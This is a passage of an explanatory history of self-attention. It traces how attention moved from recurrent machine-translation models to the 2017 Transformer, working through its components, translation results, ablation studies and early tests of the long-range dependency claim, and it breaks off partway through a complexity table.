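# How the Transformer's self-attention spread from machine translation to pre-trained language models

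## Translation with recurrent networks before 2017

The Transformer is a neural network design that researchers at Google published in 2017 for machine translation. It relies on self-attention, an operation that gives each position in a text a weighted average of vectors from other positions, with weights that depend on the content. Within two years it had become the standard design for language models, which were trained on large amounts of plain text. Most of its parts had precedents. Attention came from translation systems that used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. Those networks were slow to train and had trouble with distant words, and both weaknesses influenced later designs.

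### Tokens, vectors and scores

A translation system first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Training sets these numbers along with the network's other weights. Tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors.

Language modelling is the task of predicting the next token from the ones before it. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and perplexity measures how badly it did on a text of $T$ tokens:

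$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

A model that spread its probability evenly over 100 tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 100. Lower perplexity is better. A neural translator is in effect a language model of the target language that also takes the source sentence as input.

Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a system's output shares with a human reference translation and runs from 0 to 100. BLEU is a rough measure, and scores can vary with the script used to compute them. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, scored the best entry in that year's WMT, an annual translation competition, at 37.0, while the competition's site, which used a different script, listed it at 35.8. A half-point gap between two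 papers is therefore weak evidence that one system is better.

### Recurrent networks and fading gradients

A recurrent network keeps a vector $h$, its state, and updates it with each token $x_t$:

$$h_t = \sigma(W^{hx}x_t + W^{hh}h_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = W^{yh}h_t$$

The matrices $W$ hold the learned weights, and $\sigma$ maps each number to the range from 0 to 1. To predict a token, the network turns $y_t$ into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each number and divides by the sum of the results. The state has a fixed size, so any information needed later in the text has to fit into it and persist through every update in between.

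In the sentence "The keys that the caretaker of the old house by the river left on the kitchen table are missing," the verb "are" must agree with "keys", but fifteen words separate them, including several singular nouns. A network that relied on the nearest noun, "table", would predict "is". This is an example of a long-range dependency, in which the correct reading or prediction of one token depends on another far away in the text.

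Learning such a dependency is harder than storing it. Training changes each weight according to a gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and here the error signal at "are" must travel back through fifteen updates to reach "keys". Each step back multiplies the signal by the recurrent weights and by the slope of $\sigma$, which is never more than 0.25. If the combined factor is 0.5, about 0.00003 of the signal remains after fifteen steps. Larger weights don't reliably solve the problem, since they tend to push $\sigma$ onto its flat ends, where the slope is close to zero, or make the gradient explode. *Gradient flow in recurrent nets*, a chapter by Hochreiter, Bengio and colleagues (2001), is the standard reference on the problem, and translation researchers were still citing it fifteen years later.

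The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, dates from 1997 and eases the problem with a second vector, the memory cell $c$:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \hat{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\hat{c}_t$ is the new content and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The gates $f$, $i$ and $o$ are vectors of values between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token and the previous state. $f$ controls how much old content to keep, $i$ how much new content to add, and $o$ how much to expose. Along the direct path from $c_{t-1}$ to $c_t$, the gradient shrinks only by the factor $f_t$. If $f_t$ stays at 0.99, 86% of the gradient remains after fifteen steps. The LSTM can learn to hold information that long, though the design doesn't guarantee that it will.

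### A whole sentence in one vector

Source and target sentences differ in length and word order, but the network above emits one output per input. Sutskever and colleagues handled this with two LSTMs, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the source sentence, and its final state becomes the decoder's starting state. The decoder then predicts one word at a time, taking each predicted word as its next input, until it produces an end-of-sentence token. During training, as *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes, the decoder receives the true translation as input, and the error is propagated back from its outputs through both networks. Each LSTM had four layers of 1,000 cells, so the encoder had to represent every sentence with 8,000 numbers, regardless of its length.

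Sutskever and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 12 million English–French sentence pairs for about ten days, using eight graphics processors (GPUs). An ensemble of five such networks scored 34.81 BLEU, compared with 33.30 for a phrase-based system, an older statistical type that assembles translations from a table of phrase pairs.

In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) tested a smaller encoder-decoder, with 1,000 hidden units, on English-to-French translation and found that it did far worse on longer sentences. It scored 20.99 BLEU on sentences of 10 to 20 words and 13.92 on the whole test set, while the phrase-based system scored 32.00 and 33.30. Given a long sentence about the distance that cannabis businesses must keep from schools and playgrounds, the network produced a French sentence about children's rights and a blood-collection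 business. Cho and colleagues argued that a vector of fixed size cannot hold a long and complicated sentence, so the network loses part of the content to keep the rest.

Their experiment could not settle the question, because they had trained the network only on sentences of up to 30 words and the longer test sentences were unlike its training data. In *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation*, Pouget-Abadie, Bahdanau and colleagues (2014) likewise reported problems from around 20 words upward, particularly for sentences longer than those in training, and noted that few corpora contain many long sentences. To address this, they divided the source sentence into clauses and translated each one separately.

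Sutskever and colleagues, however, saw no decline in translation quality on sentences under 35 words and only a minor one on the longest sentences. They credited this to feeding in the source sentence backwards, which raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6 and lowered perplexity from 5.8 to 4.7. Reversal doesn't change the size of the vector or the average distance between a source word and its translation, but it puts the first source words next to the first target words, which gives training some short dependencies to start from. At least part of the difficulty was therefore in propagating gradients over long distances, which a bigger vector alone would not have fixed.

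### Attention between decoder and source

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, did away with the single vector. Their encoder runs one recurrent network forwards over the source and another backwards, and joins the two states at each position $j$ into a vector $h_j$, which describes that word with its surroundings. The decoder keeps all of these vectors available. Before producing output word $i$, it compares its own previous state $s_{i-1}$ with every source position:

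$$e_{ij} = v^{\top}\tanh(U h_j + W s_{i-1})$$

Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the weighted average of the source vectors becomes an input for the next prediction:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}h_j$$

(Here $c_i$ is a summary of the source, not the LSTM's memory cell.) This formula is called additive scoring because it adds the two transformed vectors before comparing them; the Transformer uses a scaled dot product instead. The whole computation is differentiable, so the network learns where to place its weights from translation errors alone, without anyone marking which words correspond. When Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights for "European Economic Area", they found that the decoder put its weight first on "Area" to produce "zone", then moved back one word at a time to complete "zone économique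 européenne".

When both were trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the plain encoder-decoder scored 17.82 BLEU and the attention model scored 26.75. An attention model trained on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, still higher than the plain model trained on sentences of up to 50. On sentences of 50 words or more, the attention model's scores held steady while the plain model's fell steeply. In one long sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, the plain model translated "based on his status as a health care worker" as "based on his state of health", while the attention model translated the phrase correctly.

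Some of the gain may come from the attention model's second, backward encoder, which the plain model lacked. The attention model was also not the best neural translator of 2014. After longer training it scored 28.45, while a single reversed LSTM from Sutskever and colleagues, with more layers and a much larger vocabulary, scored 30.59 without attention. *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) gives better evidence on sentence length by comparing deep networks with and without attention on English to French. The deep encoder-decoder without attention beat an earlier four-layer one at nearly all lengths, but on long sentences it fell behind the attention model, whose quality held up beyond 70 words.

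Bahdanau and colleagues' attention method has to compute a score for every pair of source and target words. They thought this was tolerable in translation, where most sentences have 15 to 40 words, but warned that it might limit the method's use in other tasks.

### Attention within one sentence

In all of these systems, the decoder attended to the source sentence, but words in the same sentence influenced one another only through the recurrent state. Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, changed that by storing a hidden vector and a memory vector for every earlier token. At each new token, their network scores all the earlier ones with an additive formula, and the weighted averages of their vectors replace $h_{t-1}$ and $c_{t-1}$ in the LSTM's update. When the network reads "are", it can therefore draw directly on the vectors it stored for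 "keys".

On the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of about a million words, this lowered perplexity from 115 for an ordinary LSTM to 108. With three layers it reached 102, compared with 107 for the best rival LSTM. The corpus's sentences average 21 words, so the test provides little evidence about links between distant words. The network was still recurrent, because the scores at each token depend on the summary from the token before.

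*A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) dropped recurrence altogether. Jakob Uszkoreit, a co-author, later co-wrote the Transformer paper. The model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. It passes each word vector through a small feed-forward network $F$, which has no state, and scores every pair of words across the two sentences by the dot product $F(a_i)^{\top}F(b_j)$. It then compares each word with an average of the other sentence's words, weighted by these scores, and adds up the results. All positions can be processed at once. The model matched the 86.3% accuracy of Cheng and colleagues' network with 382,000 parameters instead of 3.4 million.

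Adding an optional step, attention among the words of each sentence, raised this to 86.8%. That step was self-attention without recurrence, a year before the Transformer. Its only information about word order was a learned adjustment for the distance between two words, with a single value for all distances above ten. With so little information about order, the model accepted "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog" as a consequence of a sentence about horses pulling a carriage that holds people and a dog. Matching words was mostly enough for this task, but translation also requires putting words in order.

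Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017) used the name "self-attention" in *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* for a mechanism different from the Transformer's. They ran an LSTM in both directions over a sentence, then took several weighted averages of its states to form a small matrix representing the sentence. A penalty during training kept the sets of weights from coinciding. The model scored 64.21% on predicting ratings from Yelp reviews, against 61.99% for an LSTM that kept only the largest value of each state component across the sentence. The parallel sets of weights resemble the Transformer's heads, but each position's weight comes from comparing its state with fixed learned vectors rather than with other positions, so only the LSTM relates words to one another.

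### Convolutional translators and parallel training

The other weakness of recurrence was speed. A GPU can perform thousands of operations at once, but it cannot start computing the hidden state $h_t$ until it has finished $h_{t-1}$. This wastes the GPU's capacity during training, when the full target sentence is already available. A convolutional network computes all positions in a layer at once, each from a fixed window of neighbours in the layer below. Each further layer widens the stretch of text that a position can draw on.

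*Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time* (Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues, 2016) introduced ByteNet, a convolutional translator that worked on single characters and had no attention. Its windows skipped positions, with gaps that doubled from layer to layer up to 16, so a few layers could connect distant characters. Short paths between distant positions were later an argument for the Transformer too. ByteNet scored 23.75 BLEU from English to German. GNMT, Google's large recurrent translator with attention, scored 22.62 using characters and 24.61 using pieces of words.

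A month before the Transformer appeared, Gehring, Auli and colleagues (2017) narrowly passed GNMT with ConvS2S, the model they presented in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*. It scored 25.16 on English to German, and 40.51 on English to French against GNMT's best of 39.92. The larger gain was in computation. The English–French model trained on eight GPUs for 37 days, about half the GPU time of a basic GNMT model, which trained on 96 GPUs for six days. ConvS2S also translated 9.3 times as fast as GNMT on a GPU of similar age.

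ConvS2S kept attention to the source and applied it in every decoder layer. In a smaller test model, going from one attention layer to five slowed training by only 4%. The English–French decoder had access to no more than 25 words of the target sentence, though its access to the entire source may have made up for much of this limit. The model still matched or beat LSTMs without that limit, which suggests that capturing long-range dependencies within the target text did little to improve scores on the translation benchmarks of the time.

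## How the 2017 Transformer works

In June 2017, a month after ConvS2S appeared, eight researchers at Google presented the Transformer, a translation model without recurrence or convolution, in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). They kept the encoder and decoder and, like ConvS2S, gave every decoder layer attention to the source. They changed how words in the same sentence influence one another, using self-attention.

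"Attention Is All You Need" lists its eight authors in random order as equal contributors, and a footnote describes what each of them did. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first models, and Noam Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the position encoding. Niki Parmar and Llion Jones tried many variants, and Jones also wrote the initial codebase. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez replaced that code with a library called Tensor2Tensor, which improved the results and sped up the research.

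The model came in two sizes, base and big. The base model represents each token as a vector of 512 numbers at every stage. Its six encoder layers revise the vectors of the source sentence. Its six decoder layers combine the result with the translation so far, and a softmax then gives a probability for each possible next token.

### Embeddings and positions

For English-to-German translation, Vaswani and colleagues split text in both languages into tokens from a shared vocabulary of about 37,000. The model looks up each token's learned vector, or embedding, multiplies it by $\sqrt{512}$ and adds a vector that encodes the token's position in the sentence.

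The model needs the second vector because attention by itself ignores order. A weighted average stays the same when the order of its terms changes, so without position information "dog" would get the same vector in "the dog bit the man" as in "the man bit the dog". Recurrent networks don't have this problem because they process words in sequence.

The position vector consists of sines and cosines:

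$$PE_{(pos,\,2i)} = \sin\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/512}}\right), \qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)} = \cos\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/512}}\right)$$

Here $pos$ is the position and $i$ runs from 0 to 255, so there are 256 pairs of numbers. Each pair acts like a clock hand turning at its own speed, from one turn every 6.3 tokens for the fastest to one every 60,000 or so for the slowest. Between positions 1 and 2, the first pair moves from (0.841, 0.540) to (0.909, −0.416), while the last pair stays very close to (0, 1).

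This formula has a convenient property. Write $\omega_i$ for the speed of pair $i$, which is $10000^{-2i/512}$. The encoding of a position $k$ steps further on is then a rotation of the original:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\sin \omega_i(pos+k)\\ \cos \omega_i(pos+k)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos \omega_i k & \sin \omega_i k\\ -\sin \omega_i k & \cos \omega_i k\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\sin \omega_i\,pos\\ \cos \omega_i\,pos\end{pmatrix}$$

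The matrix depends on the offset $k$ but not on $pos$. One set of learned weights could therefore pick out "the token three places back" anywhere in a sentence, and Vaswani and colleagues guessed that this would make relative positions easy to learn. They also hoped that the formula would work for sentences longer than those in training. But replacing it with a learned vector for each position only lowered BLEU on their development set from 25.8 to 25.7, so the choice hardly mattered for ordinary translation.

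### Scaled dot-product attention

An attention operation multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The query at one position and the key at another together determine how much the first draws on the second. The value is the content that passes between them. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

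$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key.

Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, a blog post introducing the model, used the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A reader needs "river" to know which kind of bank this is. Suppose that the model is computing a new vector for "bank", that $d_k$ is 4, and that only three other words matter. The numbers here are invented:

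| Word | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| arrived | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| crossing | (1, 1, 1, −1) | (1, 1) |

If the query for "bank" is (1, 1, 1, 1), its dot products with the three keys are 4, 0 and 2. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives 2, 0 and 1. The softmax exponentiates these to 7.389, 1 and 2.718 and divides each by their sum, 11.107, which gives weights of about 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. The output is the weighted average of the values:

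$$0.665\,(1,0) + 0.090\,(0,1) + 0.245\,(1,1) \approx (0.910,\ 0.335)$$

Two thirds of the weight goes to "river", so the new vector for "bank" draws mostly on content from "river". Uszkoreit reported that the English–French model did attend directly from "bank" to "river" in this sentence.

Without the division, the weights would have been noticeably more lopsided, at 0.867, 0.016 and 0.117. The effect grows with $d_k$. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product is a sum of $d_k$ terms that each have variance 1, so its variance is $d_k$ and its typical size is $\sqrt{d_k}$. In the base model $d_k$ is 64, and raw scores 8 apart would be common. The softmax of two such scores is 0.9997 and 0.0003. A small change in either score then barely changes the weights, because the slope is the product of the two weights, about 0.0003. Almost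 no gradient would pass through the scores during training. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ leaves the two scores 1 apart and raises the slope to about 0.2.

Vaswani and colleagues suspected this but did not prove it. They wanted to explain an earlier finding that unscaled dot products did worse than Bahdanau's additive scoring when $d_k$ was large. They preferred dot products because a GPU can compute all of them in one matrix multiplication, which is much faster in practice and takes less memory.

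### Several heads in parallel

Each attention layer in the base model runs eight such operations, or heads, side by side. Every head has its own matrices, which reduce the 512 numbers to queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each. The layer then joins the eight outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix, $W^O$:

$$\text{MultiHead}(Q,K,V) = [\text{head}_1;\dots;\text{head}_8]\,W^O, \qquad \text{head}_i = \text{Attention}(QW_i^Q, KW_i^K, VW_i^V)$$

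In self-attention, the $Q$, $K$ and $V$ on the left are the same set of vectors, the output of the layer below. Because each head uses short vectors, eight heads take about as much computation as one full-width head.

To see what extra heads add in the "bank" example, suppose a second head matches nouns with their verbs and gives "river", "arrived" and "crossing" raw scores of 0, 4 and 0. After scaling and softmax, the weights are about 0.107, 0.787 and 0.107. With the same values as before, the output is (0.213, 0.893). Together, the two heads pass four numbers, (0.910, 0.335, 0.213, 0.893), to $W^O$, which can use the first two as information about the kind of bank and the last two as information about what happened there.

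A single head serving both purposes might average the two sets of weights, giving 0.386, 0.439 and 0.176. Its output would be (0.561, 0.614), a blend in which neither word stands out. The blend would be the same if the heads had traded roles, with the first picking out "arrived" and the second "river", whereas joining the two heads' outputs keeps those cases distinct.

### Three uses of attention

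In the encoder, queries, keys and values all come from the source sentence, and every position can draw on every other, before or after it. One layer can link any two words, which Vaswani and colleagues expected to help with dependencies between distant words. Uszkoreit illustrated this with two English sentences. "It" refers to an animal in the first and to a street in the second. The French words for these differ in gender, so the translation of "it" has to differ too, and the Transformer got both right. Between the fifth and sixth layers, one of the eight heads gave more weight to "animal" in the first sentence and to "street" in the second. This hand-picked example doesn't establish that the head was responsible for the correct pronoun.

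Decoder self-attention works the same way on the target sentence, except that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. During training, the decoder receives the whole correct translation at once, shifted by one place, and predicts the token at every position. If a position could attend to later ones, it could copy the answer. The causal mask prevents this by setting the scores of all later positions to $-\infty$ before the softmax, which gives them weights of zero. If the scaled scores are 2, 0 and 1 and the third is masked, the weights are 0.881, 0.119 and 0.

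The mask allows parallel training. A 30-token translation provides 30 predictions, and the decoder can compute them all in one pass because none depends on later tokens. When translating a new sentence, the decoder still has to produce one token at a time, as a recurrent decoder does.

Cross-attention connects the encoder and decoder. Its queries come from the decoder and its keys and values from the output of the last encoder layer, so each position in the translation can draw on the whole source sentence. Attention played the same role in Bahdanau and colleagues' earlier model, but their decoder had a single attention operation, while the Transformer has eight heads in each of six layers.

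After the last decoder layer, the model compares the vector at each position with the embeddings of all 37,000 tokens, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The model uses the same embedding matrix for source tokens, target tokens and the output. Vaswani and colleagues generated translations with beam search, which keeps several partial translations (here four) and extends the most probable ones.

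### Feed-forward layers, residual connections and normalisation

The paper's title overstates what attention does. Every encoder and decoder layer also contains a feed-forward network, and most of the model's non-embedding weights are there. The network processes each position separately, with the same weights for all positions:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\ xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The feed-forward network expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and reduces the result to 512 again. Its two matrices hold about 2.1 million weights, twice as many as the four matrices of an attention sub-layer. The whole base model has roughly 25 million weights in feed-forward networks and 19 million in attention. Most of the rest are in the embeddings.

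Attention moves information between positions, but for any given set of attention weights, its output is only a linear mixture of the values. The feed-forward network can transform that mixture in non-linear ways. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposes reading each of the 2,048 columns of $W_1$ as a key and the matching row of $W_2$ as a value. If the input matches a key, the network adds the corresponding value to its output in proportion to the match. This is almost the same calculation as attention, except that the keys and values are fixed after training and no softmax forces the weights to sum to one. The paper conjectures that each key responds to some pattern in the text and that its value favours the tokens likely to come next.

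A residual connection surrounds every attention and feed-forward sub-layer. The sub-layer's output doesn't replace its input but is added to it, and the model then normalises the sum:

$$\text{output} = \text{LayerNorm}(x + \text{Sublayer}(x))$$

Designers of deep networks had adopted residual connections because they give gradients a direct route back through many layers. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that in a stack of attention layers they have a second function. Attention replaces each vector with an average of several vectors, and averaging makes vectors more alike. As they become more alike, so do their attention weights, which speeds up the next round of averaging. For a single head, with $\text{res}(X)$ measuring how far the vectors in $X$ are from being identical, one layer satisfies

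$$\lVert \text{res}(X') \rVert \le \frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d_k}}\ \lVert \text{res}(X) \rVert^{3}$$

where $\beta$ is a limit on the size of the weights. If the factor in front is 1 and the difference starts at 0.5, it is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. A deep network made of attention alone would soon have the same vector at every position, and no way to tell the words apart.

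The proof guarantees this collapse only when the weights and the initial differences are small enough, but in experiments it happened more widely. When Dong and colleagues removed the residual connections from three trained Transformer language models, the vectors converged rapidly in all three. With the connections in place, some of the signal can bypass any layer unchanged, and the collapse does not occur. Feed-forward networks slow the collapse in theory, though they didn't appear to in this experiment. Dong and colleagues cautioned that it was not a fair test of their effect, because removing the connections after training gave the networks inputs quite unlike those they had learned from.

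Layer normalisation has no effect on the collapse, by the same analysis. It serves to keep numbers in a manageable range. For a vector $v$ whose components have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it computes

$$\text{LayerNorm}(v) = \gamma\,\frac{v-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

with learned $\gamma$ and $\beta$ (a different $\beta$ from the one above). Where the normalisation goes turned out to matter a good deal. The 2017 model normalises after adding the residual, and it needs a careful start: Vaswani and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from near zero over the first 4,000 steps and only then let it decline.

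Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, trained the model without this warm-up. On a small German–English dataset, it reached 8.45 BLEU instead of about 34. With a 500-step warm-up, it reached 31.16 at one peak learning rate and 2.77 at twice that rate. They argue that in an untrained model of this design, the gradients near the output are large, so full-sized steps destabilise training. Normalising the input of each sub-layer instead, $x + \text{Sublayer}(\text{LayerNorm}(x))$, keeps the early gradients moderate, which let them train without the warm-up.

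Recent work suggests that a Transformer can do without normalisation if something else limits extreme values. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces each normalisation layer with $\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$, a curve that flattens for large inputs and can be applied without computing a mean or standard deviation. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that a similar curve, based on the Gaussian distribution, did better than layer normalisation on images, speech and DNA sequences.

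### Translation results

Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on about 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 36 million for English to French, using one machine with eight GPUs. The base model took 12 hours to train, and the big model took three and a half days. The big model used vectors of 1,024 numbers, 16 attention heads and feed-forward networks twice as wide as the base model's. It had 213 million weights, compared with 65 million in the base model.

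The table compares both with earlier systems. MoE was a recurrent translation model from Google that used only part of its very large set of weights for each token. Compute is in units of $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations.

| Model | EN–DE BLEU | EN–FR BLEU | EN–DE cost | EN–FR cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.9 | 23 | 140 |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 | 150 |
| MoE | 26.0 | 40.6 | 20 | 120 |
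| GNMT ensemble | 26.3 | 41.2 | 180 | 1,100 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 77 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 | 23 |

On English to German, the big model scored 28.4 BLEU, two points above the best earlier ensemble. The base model also beat every earlier system, with about a third of the computation used to train a single ConvS2S model. The big model used less computation than the ensembles only, since it took as much as GNMT and more than twice as much as ConvS2S. On English to French, the big model used less than a quarter of the computation of any earlier system in the paper's comparison. The base model did poorly on that pair, scoring below even GNMT.

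Vaswani and colleagues calculated these training compute figures by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and an estimated speed for each type of GPU, rather than by counting operations. A system that left its GPUs half idle would therefore have a figure twice as high as it needed to be. This is a fair measure for someone paying for the machines, but it depends on the quality of the code as well as the architecture.

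The French score is also less certain than the German one. The current version of the paper gives 41.8 in the abstract and the results table but 41.0 in the running text, and an earlier version gives 41.0 throughout. The Transformer beat every earlier single model at either score, but it beat the ensembles of GNMT and ConvS2S only if the score was 41.8. Ott, Edunov and colleagues (2018) used the lower figure when they compared results in *Scaling Neural Machine Translation*.

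Ott and colleagues also pointed out that the Transformer and ConvS2S were trained on different German data. The Transformer's came from WMT 2016, although the 2017 paper describes it as the WMT 2014 set, while ConvS2S used the 2014 data. How much this helped the Transformer is unclear. Scoring conventions add to the uncertainty. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored the same translations under several common conventions and found differences of up to 1.8 points, mostly because the conventions split the reference translation into tokens differently. Post could not work out exactly which convention Vaswani and colleagues had followed.

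Others soon reproduced the main result, so none of this puts it in doubt. Ott and colleagues matched the big model's score of 26.4 on the development set. They then trained the same architecture with much larger batches and a higher learning rate, and reached 29.3 on German and 43.2 on French. The 2017 scores were therefore some way below what the architecture could reach.

### Effects of changing the parts

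Vaswani and colleagues varied the base model to find out which design choices mattered. They measured BLEU for English-to-German translation on a development set rather than the test set above. The unchanged model scored 25.8.

| Change to the base model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| 1 head instead of 8 | 24.9 |
| 4 heads | 25.5 |
| 16 heads | 25.8 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 |
| Keys of 32 numbers instead of 64 | 25.4 |
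| Keys of 16 numbers | 25.1 |
| 2 layers instead of 6 | 23.7 |
| 4 layers | 25.3 |
| 8 layers | 25.5 |
| Feed-forward width 1,024 instead of 2,048 | 25.4 |
| Feed-forward width 4,096 | 26.2 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
| Learned positions | 25.7 |

The amount of computation was the same for every number of heads. Going from one head to eight raised the score by 0.9 points, which fits the argument about blurring, but the model with one head still worked quite well. With 32 heads, each query and key has only 16 numbers, which may be too few to match words reliably, since cutting the keys to 16 numbers while keeping eight heads also lowered the score. Vaswani and colleagues inferred that judging which words belong together is hard and that a more elaborate function than a dot product might work better.

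Depth mattered more than the number of heads. Using two layers instead of six lowered BLEU by 2.1 points. Eight layers gave a slightly better perplexity than six but a lower BLEU score. Label smoothing, a training technique that discourages the model from assigning too much probability to any one token, worsened perplexity from 4.67 to 4.92 but raised BLEU from 25.3 to 25.8. Dropout, which sets a random tenth of certain values to zero during training so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any of them, raised BLEU by 1.2 points, more than the extra heads did.

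Doubling the width of the feed-forward networks raised the BLEU score to 26.2, the best result from any single change in the table. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little, because retraining a model from a new random start can shift the score by that much.

### How much depends on self-attention

None of the experiments above replaced self-attention while keeping the rest of the Transformer. Domhan (2018) did this in *How Much Attention Do You Need?*, starting from a recurrent translation model and adding the Transformer's other parts one after another. Each score is the average of three training runs on English-to-German translation, using models half as wide as the 2017 base model.

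The recurrent model began at 23.8 BLEU, and the Transformer scored 27.6. Using several heads for attention to the source raised the recurrent model's score to 24.4, but adding position encodings and layer normalisation lowered it to 24.0. Attending to the source in every decoder layer, instead of once, raised it to 25.5, and adding feed-forward networks raised it to 26.7. The model was now a Transformer with recurrent networks in place of self-attention, and it had closed 2.9 points of the 3.8-point gap. A convolutional version reached 26.9.

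On this evidence, most of the Transformer's advantage in quality came from parts that a recurrent translation model could have adopted. One was cross-attention, which translation models had used since 2014. Self-attention accounted for the remaining BLEU point or so. It also allowed parallel training, which the recurrent version lacks and BLEU doesn't measure. The result also varied with the language pair. From Latvian to English, the convolutional version scored about two points below the Transformer.

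Domhan also replaced self-attention in only the encoder or only the decoder. With convolution in the decoder the score stayed at 27.6, but with convolution in the encoder it fell to 26.6. Recurrent networks gave 27.4 in the decoder and 27.2 in the encoder. So self-attention was more useful for reading the source than for keeping track of the translation so far. When self-attention was removed from the decoder and not replaced, the decoder could use only the previous word, the current position and the source, but the model still scored 25.3.

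Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, experimented with attention in a language model, where there is no source sentence and self-attention is the only link between words. They left the matrices that produce queries and keys at their random starting values and trained everything else. Attention in this model still depends on content, since the queries and keys come from word vectors that training can adjust. Its log perplexity was 3.07 on Wikipedia text, compared with 2.78 for the normal model, and 3.16 on educational web pages, compared with 3.05. They described this as competitive. The Wikipedia figures correspond to ordinary perplexities of about 22 and 16, a considerable gap, though much smaller than one might expect from random matrices. In another variant, each position received a fixed random mixture of the others whatever the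 words were, and its perplexity was about 42.

Two artificial tasks separated the roles of attention and the feed-forward networks more clearly. In the first, the model read up to 30 pairs of symbols and then had to give the partner of one symbol, which requires finding the right place in the text. The normal model and one with frozen, random feed-forward networks both scored 100%, the model with random queries and keys 97%, and the one with fixed mixtures 11%. The second task was to memorise about 262,000 arbitrary associations during training. The normal model again scored 100%, the one with random queries and keys 69%, the one with fixed mixtures 67%, and the one with frozen feed-forward networks only 19%. This last model had half as many trainable weights as the normal one, but it also stored less in each one, 1.13 bits compared with 2.98.

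## The claim about long-range dependencies and its first tests, 2017–2019

"Attention Is All You Need" gives three reasons for replacing recurrence with self-attention: it takes less computation on short texts, it runs in parallel, and it puts distant words only one step apart. The third reason grew into the broader claim that attention captures long-range dependencies. The paper supported this claim with a theoretical argument and a few pictures. Other researchers began to test it in 2018 and found that the Transformer linked distant words about as well as good recurrent networks.

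### The path-length argument

The path length between two positions is the number of network steps a signal takes to get from one to the other. Vaswani and colleagues argued that long-range dependencies are hard to learn partly because signals must travel long paths, forwards when the network makes a prediction and backwards when training adjusts its weights. Shorter paths should make these dependencies easier to learn, so self-attention, which has the shortest paths, should learn them most easily.

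In the earlier sentence, "are" has to agree with "keys" across fifteen words. A recurrent network passes the signal through fifteen updates. Ordinary convolutions with a three-word window need eight layers to cover the distance, and dilated convolutions, which skip positions as ByteNet's did, need three. Self-attention connects the two words in one layer.

Kalchbrenner and colleagues had made this argument for ByteNet a year earlier, citing the same chapter by Hochreiter and colleagues as evidence that distance makes learning harder. Gehring and colleagues had made a similar case for ConvS2S.

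Vaswani and colleagues compared the designs in a table. In it, $n$ is the number of tokens, $d$ the length of each token's vector, $k$ the width of a convolution's window, and $r$ the number of neighbours that a restricted form of self-attention can reach. $O(n)$ means a quantity grows in proportion to $n$, and $O(1)$ means it stays constant.

| Design | Longest path | Steps that must run in order | Computation in one layer |
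|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | $O(n)$ | $O(n)$ | $O(nd^2)$ |
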